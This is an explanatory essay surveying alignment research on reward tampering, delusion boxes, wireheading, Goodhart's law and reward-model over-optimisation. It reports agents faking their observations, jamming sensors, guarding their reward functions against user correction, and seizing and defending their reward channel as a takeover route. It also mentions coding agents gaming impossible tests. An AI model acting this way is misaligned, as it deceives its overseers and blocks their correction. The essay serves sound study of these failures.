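*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an agent whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room, and a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. The designers' goal is *environmental* because it concerns the plate, not the video or the reward. As long as the reward arrives only when the fruit is there, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to deliver the fruit. But the agent could get the reward without delivering the fruit if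 it can make fake apricots that fool the observer, take over the button, change how a button press reaches it, or write the reward directly into its own input.

Arbital turns this into a small mathematical problem. Hidden variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ describe the room, and $E_1$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. During training, the designers limit the strength of the agent's actions so that the reward always equals $E_1$. When they later relax the limits, the agent can affect other variables, some of which produce reward more easily and without an apricot. An agent trained by current methods would probably switch to the easier source, whereas a good design would use its new abilities to deliver apricots more reliably. Arbital doesn't allow the designers to simply switch off learning. They also may not rely on a sensor that the agent can never fool, because a capable agent could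 put a screen in front of any camera.

One approach is to identify what causes the signal. While the agent is still passive, the designers pick out the hidden variable that matters and build the agent to pursue it. The other approach is to train the agent not to interfere. Each time a wider range of actions opens up a shortcut, the designers use an extra signal to mark the resulting reward as fake. After several rounds they turn the extra signal off, hoping that the agent has learned to avoid new shortcuts.

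The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in the article that the second approach is closer to what people could try with existing software, but that it may teach too narrow a lesson. He asks what would happen if somebody else began interfering with the reward button. An agent that pursues apricots has a reason to discount the button and look at the plate, but an agent that has learned only to avoid interfering with the button may not. Yudkowsky allows that, in the best case, an agent might learn to avoid interference by identifying causes. Arbital describes the problem as untested.

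### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked in 2011 which kinds of agent would fool themselves if they could. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. If the world produces the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$, where $d$ is a program that the agent itself chooses. Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents that learn in the same way but maximise different things:

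| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | To report the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | To produce the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | To produce a series that is easy to predict |
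| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because a real box delivers 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

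$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, but 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. It can become that confident by exploring its surroundings.

The goal-seeking agent fakes success even more readily. Its formula halves the value of reaching the goal with each step of delay. If honest success takes ten steps and a faked series takes three, faking has the higher value once $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. So replacing a reward with a goal does not help if the goal is still defined by what the agent observes, as it is for a robot built to make its counter read twenty.

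The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because it learns most from observations it could not have predicted, and the box can show it only what the agent itself has programmed. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version of the agent but do not fully prove it. The resistance has limited practical use, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to deliver an apricot.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

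Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to assign an agent an ordinary task without giving it an incentive to use the delusion box. He began with the example of his own dogs, which he could not see as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from his mental picture of the house. Because he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid anything that would make that picture less accurate.

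Hibbard's agent evaluates a history $h$ of its actions and observations in two steps. It first infers the most probable model of its environment,

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the probability that it gave model $q$ at the start, with simpler models favoured. It then calculates utility from the hidden states in that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

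Here $q$ is the chosen model and $z$ is one possible history of the hidden states. The design works only because $h$ includes the agent's own actions. If the agent hangs a photograph of an apricot in front of its camera, $h$ includes that action, so under a good model the resulting image is not evidence of a real apricot.

Hibbard tested the idea on a tiny world with three on–off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and it scores 1 whenever its guess matches $r$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The variable $s$ is on if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent can overwrite both observations with any values.

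If the agent keeps watching, it can always guess correctly, because $r$ is now what $s$ was one step ago. If it overwrites its observations, it has to calculate $s$ from older values, and errors from the 1% surprises accumulate. By Hibbard's rules, its guesses would be right 99% of the time shortly after it stopped watching, but only about two-thirds of the time after 100 steps. Overwriting its observations would gain it nothing, because its score does not depend on what its sensors show. Hibbard proves that this agent will not use the delusion box.

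The agent has reason to keep observing because it is uncertain. Hibbard notes that in a world without random changes, an agent that had learned an accurate model could stop observing and lose nothing. PLANEX had a related weakness, since it stopped as soon as it could prove from its model that the task was complete. Hibbard also argues from examples and does not show that a broad class of agents would behave this way.

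The model has to be accurate, too. Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. An agent that cares about the state of the world has a reason to look for such mistakes, but it may not find them in time.

### Treating reward as evidence

In Hibbard's approach, the designer has to describe the goal in terms of the agent's model. This is difficult for a goal such as making people happy, and even harder if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter instead let the agent learn the goal by treating rewards as evidence about which states of the world are good.

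The agent has two sets of beliefs, $B$ and $C$. $B$ predicts which state $s$ each action $a$ will lead to and which reward $r$ the sensor will report there. $C$ assigns a probability to each candidate utility function $u$, and so predicts what an accurate sensor would report. The agent values an action by the expected utility of the resulting state, weighting each utility function by the probability it will have after the reward arrives.

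This alone does not stop it from tampering. Suppose a chess-playing agent can bring about a neutral position or a loss. One candidate utility function, $u_1$, assigns 0 to the neutral position and −1 to the loss, while another, $u_2$, assigns them 0 and 1, as if losing were the aim. The agent correctly considers $u_1$ more likely, with a probability of 2/3. But it can also jam its sensor to always report 1. If it loses with the sensor jammed, the reported reward of 1 contradicts $u_1$, so the agent will conclude that $u_2$ is right and that the loss is worth 1. Since the neutral position is worth only 0, the agent jams the sensor and loses on purpose, which creates false evidence that losing was the goal.

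Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if, in every state it could lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every possible reward. With the sensor jammed after a loss, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 100%, while $C$ gives it only 1/3, so the agent may not jam the sensor in this way. They prove that among allowed actions the value of an action reduces to

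$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reported reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent cannot increase the value by changing the report. A loss is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the agent tries to avoid it.

The rule resembles the residual test for wheel slip, but the agent applies it to a plan before acting. It compares what the sensor will report with what an accurate sensor should report, given the agent's beliefs about the goal. The agent can still learn from rewards it did not arrange. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to open the door should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

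In the toy experiment, a standard reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state where a false sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent only states with an honest sensor. However, the rule does not strictly require an honest sensor. In the neutral chess position, both candidate functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 would pass. The agent has no incentive to jam the sensor there, but an accident could jam it, and other people could still tamper with it. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is honest, and ensuring this in a realistic system remains an open problem.

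### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent may also be able to change the rule that turns a state of the world into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also reverse the sign of either reward by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises its total future reward makes both rewards positive and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

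One fix, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. Let $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ be the reward for state $S_t$ under the settings $\Theta_t$ in force at time $t$. At time $k$, a standard agent plans to maximise the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future times, whereas the fixed agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. The agent then gains nothing directly by reversing a sign, because it still scores the imagined rocks and diamonds by the old settings.

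But changing the agent's settings would change what it does later. If it takes this into account, it has a reason to protect its current settings from everyone, including the user. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. It has not tampered with the signs, but it pursues the wrong goal and prevents anyone from correcting it.

The agent can instead plan as though its present settings will govern all its later actions, even though they may change. It then has no reason to avoid a correction or to seek one. It doesn't take a detour to avoid the user, doesn't touch the signs, and collects diamonds after the correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

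They also consider an agent that treats corrections as evidence about what the user wants, much as the chess agent treats rewards. If it trusts the user, it goes to the user as soon as possible. The agent might seek information too forcefully, for instance by interrogating people. It could also ignore a valid correction if its designer had given it wrong assumptions about how users behave.

These conclusions rest on diagrams in which arrows represent cause and effect. If no chain of arrows runs from an action through the reward function to a reward that the agent is maximising, then changing the function cannot be a means to that reward, however capable the agent is. This guarantee holds only if the diagram is accurate. For example, the diagrams assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent. If people could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince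 them that the agent would cooperate.

An agent can tamper with the information its reward function uses even when the function itself is protected. If the function awards a point for an *image* of an apricot, the agent could earn the point by hanging up a photograph of one. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from tampering with the function, and argue that a combination of designs can remove the incentive for both. Hibbard's model-based utility addresses tampering with the information, and the present-function rule addresses changes to the function.

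### The message and what it refers to

All these designs assume that the agent acquires the right goal. If it learns the goal from data, the data may fit the intended goal and the reading equally well. In the apricot example, the fruit, its image and the button press always occurred together during training. An agent would have behaved the same way whichever of them it pursued, and more training of the same kind would not distinguish them. Nothing in the data marks the fruit as the true goal either, since a photographer working on a cookbook would want the image and need the fruit only as a prop.

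The designers can separate the image from the reward by showing the camera a photograph and withholding the reward. This rules out the image as the goal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that no observation can rule out one other alternative, because the agent can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them.

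Their example is a box that displays a number rating the state of the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The reward could follow either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To test this, the agent can hold a paper marked 1 in front of the camera while the box displays 0. It receives a reward of 1, which fits the second explanation and contradicts the first. An agent that maximises reward then has a reason to keep the paper in place. In The Decoder's account of the argument, the agent goes on using more and more energy to protect the camera, because it can always reduce the risk of damage a little further. Similarly, Ring and Orseau found that in a simplified case, where the world could alter the agent's code, an ideal reward-maximising agent with a delusion box would behave exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive.

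In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument. The first is that the agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. The second is that it rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning. The third is that it has no strong built-in bias against the explanation in which reward follows the camera. The fourth is that it loses little by running an experiment to tell the explanations apart. The fifth is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything theoretically possible, including control of its reward. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

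The last two assumptions do not hold for a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot reach its own camera. Designers can most directly try to change the assumption about bias. The designer of Hibbard's agent specifies a variable in the world, so the agent does not have to infer from its rewards that the world matters more than the reading. For agents that learn their goal, the bias has to come from the list of candidate utility functions. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that some candidates directly endorse self-delusion, so they consider functions that ignore the condition of the sensors. On a strict version of Sutton's view, in which a fact reduces to predicted sensations, even the distinction between the world and the reading is hard to state, because a flawless fake apricot would satisfy every prediction. Theorems on corrupted rewards show that extra sources of reward can sometimes expose a corrupted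 one. This works only if the agent cannot influence all of them.

### Finding the apricot in a learned model

Hibbard's designer faces a different difficulty, because the utility function has to refer to part of a model that the agent has not yet learned. In his small example, the designer described the target as the variable the agent could not observe, and only one variable fit that description. For real tasks, Hibbard suggests descriptions in words, pictures or sounds, and he assumes that an algorithm can match them to the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

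Researchers call this the *pointers problem*, because the designer has to point at the right feature of a model. It is closely related to *ontology identification*, which means finding where the things people care about appear in a model that may divide up the world differently. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists as an open problem what an agent should do when it discovers that its goal was defined in terms that do not fit the real world. For instance, an agent might replace a model made of objects with one made of atoms, in which no single variable stands for an apricot.

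Too many matches are just as troublesome. A good model of the room could contain the fruit, the image of the fruit and the observer's belief that the fruit is there. The observer's labels don't reliably pick out the fruit itself, because they depend on what the observer believes. When the simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object, people approved, so "the observer thinks the hand is holding it" predicted their labels better than "the hand is holding it".

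*Half-baked idea*, an informal online proposal that nobody has turned into a working method, tries to separate objects from their images without such labels. In its example, an AI watches animals in a room through a camera. The designer specifies properties of the moving shapes, such as continuous motion and certain relative speeds, and the AI searches for the world model that contains the most objects with those properties. The shapes on the camera's screen qualify, but the world also contains many animals that never appear on the screen, so a model of the world should contain more qualifying objects than a model of the screen. The proposal includes the caveat that the search needs some limit on complexity, because otherwise a model could contain any number of invented objects. One commenter objected that the AI might attach the properties to atoms or individual cells, and that such failures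 are easy to overlook in toy worlds.

The researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful about matching. As the proposal's author summarises his view, all reasoning systems converge on the same set of abstractions, and it is easy to find the one for real diamonds among them. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives some mathematical support for this. It considers two models that make the same predictions using different hidden variables, and gives conditions under which a variable in one is sure to have a translation in the other. Roughly, several separate parts of the world must each contain enough information to reveal the variable. This condition is promising for everyday objects, which people can recognise from many angles. But a proof that a translation exists does not show where to find it in a neural network, and two models that predict equally well may both be wrong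 about a new situation.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

The agents in these arguments all maximise a formula. A planning program such as PLANEX has something close to this, because a person gives it an explicit goal, but a trained neural network may have nothing similar. Alex Turner, an AI-safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people should not expect reinforcement learning to produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake. Training strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action, but the resulting policy does not have to represent the reward, let alone aim for it.

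On this account, a system trained with the apricot button might come to pursue apricots, or round orange things on plates, and have no interest in the button. Even if it later understood that pressing the button would bring reward, it would judge that option by the aims it already had. A person can likewise refuse a drug they know would be intensely pleasurable.

Turner's argument weakens the inference from "designers trained this system with reward" to "this system will seize its reward channel". It does not apply to an agent that explicitly plans to maximise predicted reward, the kind Ring and Orseau analysed. Nor does it show that training will produce the intended goal. For example, a system that learned to pursue the image of an apricot instead of the fruit would hang up a photograph even if it did not pursue reward.

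The argument also offers little protection if the system tampers during training, because training then reinforces the tampering whether or not the system was seeking reward. The coding agents that passed impossible tests may have learned their shortcuts this way. Their behaviour alone cannot show whether passing was a goal in itself or they were repeating methods that had worked before.

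## The proxy-objective view: every check is itself a proxy

A camera, a written test, a trained judge and a goal defined by the state of the world can each expose errors that a simpler measurement misses. Researchers who study proxy objectives accept this but doubt that the benefit lasts. Once a designer trains or selects a system for passing a new check, the check becomes part of the target, and its previously measured error rate no longer applies.

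Suppose the ten-metre robot must now pass both its wheel count and a camera check. A policy that really drives passes 90% of the time, because its wheels slip on a tenth of its drives and the camera detects this. One policy in a thousand spins its wheels in front of a moving poster, which passes both checks every time. If each round of training changes a policy's share in proportion to how often it passes, these invented numbers give the spinning policies 0.3% of the total after 10 rounds, 16% after 50 and 97% after 100. The checks are no worse than they were at the start, but the harder the designer optimises, the more common the one case they get wrong becomes.

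### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it as a means of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this, which often occur together.

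*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a factory tests hundreds of robots to find which one drives furthest on a battery charge. True distances average 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 30 m, and the counters' errors also have a standard deviation of 30 m. A robot with a reading of 1,080 m is probably a good robot that also had a lucky error. If distances and errors are independent and normally distributed, its expected true distance is

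$$1000 + 80 \times \frac{30^2}{30^2 + 30^2} = 1040\ \text{m}.$$

Every inexact measure has this problem, but Demski and Garrabrant consider it the easiest form to beat, because the factory can discount high readings as above. The top-scoring robot is also still the best choice, though that can change if very large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the distribution of extreme errors determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it. For instance, if some counters occasionally jump by 5,000 m, the top of the factory's list will contain robots with faulty counters instead of good ones.

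In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. At walking pace, a robot covers more ground when its wheels turn faster. If an engineer learns this from slow drives and then trains the robot to maximise wheel speed, the robot will reach speeds at which its tyres lose their grip. The engineer may have fitted too simple a curve, with an error that is too small to notice at low speed but grows at high speed. Or the physics may change at some threshold, as when a rolling tyre begins to slide, and then no amount of data from slow drives would reveal the problem.

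*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Suppose a robot's humidity sensor reads low on days when the floor is dry and the wheels grip well. If an engineer puts a heater beside the sensor, the readings drop but the floor stays wet.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if the factory pays a contractor for each metre on the counter, the contractor has a reason to run the robots overnight with their wheels off the ground.

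### A proxy that leaves something out

An accurate measure can still fail if it omits part of the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_L)$, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, represents limited resources. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

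They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score better.

For example, suppose a delivery robot divides ten minutes between carrying boxes, for $x$ minutes, and watching for people, for $y$ minutes. True utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra minute of either activity is worth less than the one before. The proxy is $x$ alone, and the robot starts with two minutes of carrying.

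| Minutes carrying | Minutes watching | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Extra time spent carrying is worth more than the watching it replaces, up to a total of five minutes. Beyond that it is worth less, and by eight minutes the whole gain is gone. Nearly two-thirds of the drop from the peak happens in the last of those minutes.

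Suppose the robot also has a third activity, such as securing the load, that takes $z$ minutes and contributes $\sqrt{z}$ to utility. If the robot maximises carrying alone, utility is still 3.16. If the designer adds a check on watching, so that the proxy becomes $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, the robot spends five minutes each on carrying and watching, and utility reaches 4.47. Dividing the time equally among all three activities would give the maximum utility, 5.48. The extra check recovers more than half of the loss, but the robot still spends no time securing the load.

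Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which incomplete proxies do unlimited harm. The condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. When this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below any chosen level, provided that a missing attribute can fall low enough.

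In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition because the harm depends on how far the attribute missing from the proxy can fall. In his example, true utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither attribute can be negative. An agent that starts with 2 of each and maximises $x$ ends with about 4.25 of $x$ and none of $y$. Compactness holds, but utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. He also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. The delivery robot's utility cannot fall below zero, but the proxy still does harm.

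Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy cannot produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it is now.

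The delivery robot meets both conditions if it starts with two minutes of carrying, because no schedule without watching gives more than 3.16. But suppose it started with one minute of each activity and stood idle for the other eight. Maximising carrying time would then raise utility from 2 to 3.16, so Actual Balance would fail even though Minimal Balance still held. Maximising an incomplete proxy can therefore improve on a wasteful starting point, even if it overshoots the best outcome.

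Neth acknowledges that these results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. The results also assume that the system keeps maximising. A robot that stops at twenty turns puts less pressure on everything else, but training that keeps raising its chance of reaching twenty restores some of that pressure.

A more capable agent may bring about a worse outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents that know their environment well and maximise a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. An untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce those images. Marklund et al. define catastrophe as performance below a threshold between these two cases. They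 prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy safe enough for a very capable agent would need an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences, whereas an agent with suitably limited abilities would avoid catastrophe and do valuable work. They have in mind settings where nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, and their argument does not cover a proxy that people revise along the way.

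### Wireheading and the barometers

*Wireheading* originally meant stimulating a person's brain to produce pleasure directly. AI researchers use the term for systems that take over their own reward signal, but they disagree about exactly what counts. In *Defining AI wireheading*, the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the intended goal, and the channel, which was meant to measure that goal, no longer does so afterwards.

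Armstrong's example is an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, or makes every barometer show a high reading. It also wireheads if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, even though the barometers then correctly measure the pressure around them. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide might be terrible for people, but he does not count it as wireheading, because the AI has changed the whole atmosphere and not just a narrow channel. The line is blurred, since the domes could grow and merge until a single dome covered the planet.

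Whether an action counts as wireheading also depends on what people want. In Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), an AI tricks a person into pressing a button that signals good behaviour. This is wireheading if the person is a tester, but if the person is a meddlesome inspector and the developers only want the button pressed, the AI is doing what they want.

Armstrong regards every case of wireheading as a case of Goodhart's law, but not every case of Goodhart's law as wireheading. For example, teachers who drill pupils for a test distort the pupils' education without taking control of the marks. One commenter on his definition asked why people should distinguish wireheading from other ways of gaming a reward, since the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. Another replied that different failures may need different remedies.

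The reply seems right for particular designs. A barometer outside the domes would reveal the domes but not the carbon dioxide problem, which can only be addressed by describing the goal more fully. An agent that judges its plans by its present reward function has no direct incentive to rewrite that function, but it may still exploit what the function omits. The objection is stronger as a warning about safety claims, because a system that never wireheads can still do serious damage by gaming its goal in other ways.

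### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far optimisation can go before a learned proxy stops helping. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers by a language model. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model against a smaller reward model and tracked how the gold-standard model scored its answers.

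They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method moved from the original policy $\pi_0$ to a new policy $\pi$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right],$$

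which is zero if the policies are the same and grows as $\pi$ favours answers that were rare under $\pi_0$. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score relative to the original policy followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the methods. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall.

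If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$ the gain has disappeared. These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula itself. They chose it from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score began to fall later. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. A better check therefore allows more useful optimisation before further optimisation becomes harmful.

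Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Regressional Goodhart alone would only make the gain smaller than the proxy predicts, at least if the errors are well behaved. They expected no adversarial effects from models this weak, and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger ones. The gold model is also a stand-in. If people approve of a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object, a gold model trained on their judgements will score it highly too, and the experiment cannot detect that error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes these results as proof of Goodhart's law, which overstates what one synthetic set-up can establish.

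*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model as an explicit proxy, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their idealised model, true rewards vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from optimisation can be no greater than

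$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. $K$ should therefore grow only with the logarithm of $M$.

The test of this prediction used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted the two larger proxies slightly worse. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

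Aouad and colleagues also cite work from 2023 to 2025 on making proxies more robust, for example by combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically. These methods reduce over-optimisation, but one cited paper's title says that combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Several reward models can share an error, just as two wheel counters can both be wrong on the same ice.

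### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. At the start, the delivery robot's owner gains about 0.35 from another minute of carrying and about 0.18 from another minute of watching, so carrying is a good proxy. After five minutes the order reverses, and the owner should reward watching instead. They also prove that such updates keep increasing utility if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Neth objects that the owner would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, even though the owner used a proxy because measurement was difficult.

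A robot can also treat its written reward function as evidence about the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as *inverse reward design*. A designer writes a reward $\hat r$ with certain environments $M$ in mind, so it is good evidence about what the designer wants there and weak evidence about anywhere else. The robot estimates the true reward $r^*$ with

$$P(r^* \mid \hat r, M) \propto P(\hat r \mid r^*, M)\,P(r^*).$$

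It assumes that a designer is more likely to write $\hat r$ if the behaviour that $\hat r$ produces in $M$ scores well under $r^*$.

Suppose a designer tests a robot only on dry concrete, then rewards it for wheel turns. Rewarding metres travelled would have produced the same behaviour on concrete, so the robot gives a 50% probability to each being what the designer wants. On ice, spinning its wheels in place is worth 10 if turns matter and 0 if metres matter, for an expected value of 5. A slower route around the ice is worth 9 either way, so the robot takes it.

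The robot's evidence is the reward function itself, whereas the chess agent learned from the rewards it received. This approach depends just as much on the robot's prior beliefs. If the robot had given turns a probability of 99%, spinning would have been worth 9.9 and the robot would have stayed on the ice. If no candidate reward includes metres, the robot cannot consider them. A robot that also avoids any action that scores badly under even one candidate may find no acceptable action in an unfamiliar place.

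*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation directly. The designer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as the routes that human drivers take, and ranks them by the proxy. The system then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original range. Suppose one ordinary drive in 10,000 causes an accident and $q$ is 0.1. Even if those drives score highest on the proxy, at most one selected drive in 1,000 will cause an accident, whereas a system that always took the top-scoring drive might cause one every time.

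The guarantee comes with lower performance. If scores follow a normal distribution and the proxy is sound, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. The guarantee is also weak for common errors. If 10% of ordinary drives slip and the proxy rates those highest, the top tenth could consist entirely of slipped drives. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. At a rate of one accident per 1,000 drives, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 independent drives is 63%.

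The simplest remedy is to stop early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising divergence from the original policy had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner, with no measurable advantage. Neth suggests optimising a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires only knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that may be hard to tell, because harm can take time to appear and unrelated events can cause a decline. With a capable AI system, the plan also assumes that people can still switch the system off.

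The delivery robot example shows how easily a decline can go unnoticed. An owner who could measure true utility exactly, but only at two, four, six and eight minutes of carrying, would record 4.24, 4.45, 4.45 and 4.24. The first clear sign of a decline would come at eight minutes, when utility had already fallen back to its two-minute level.

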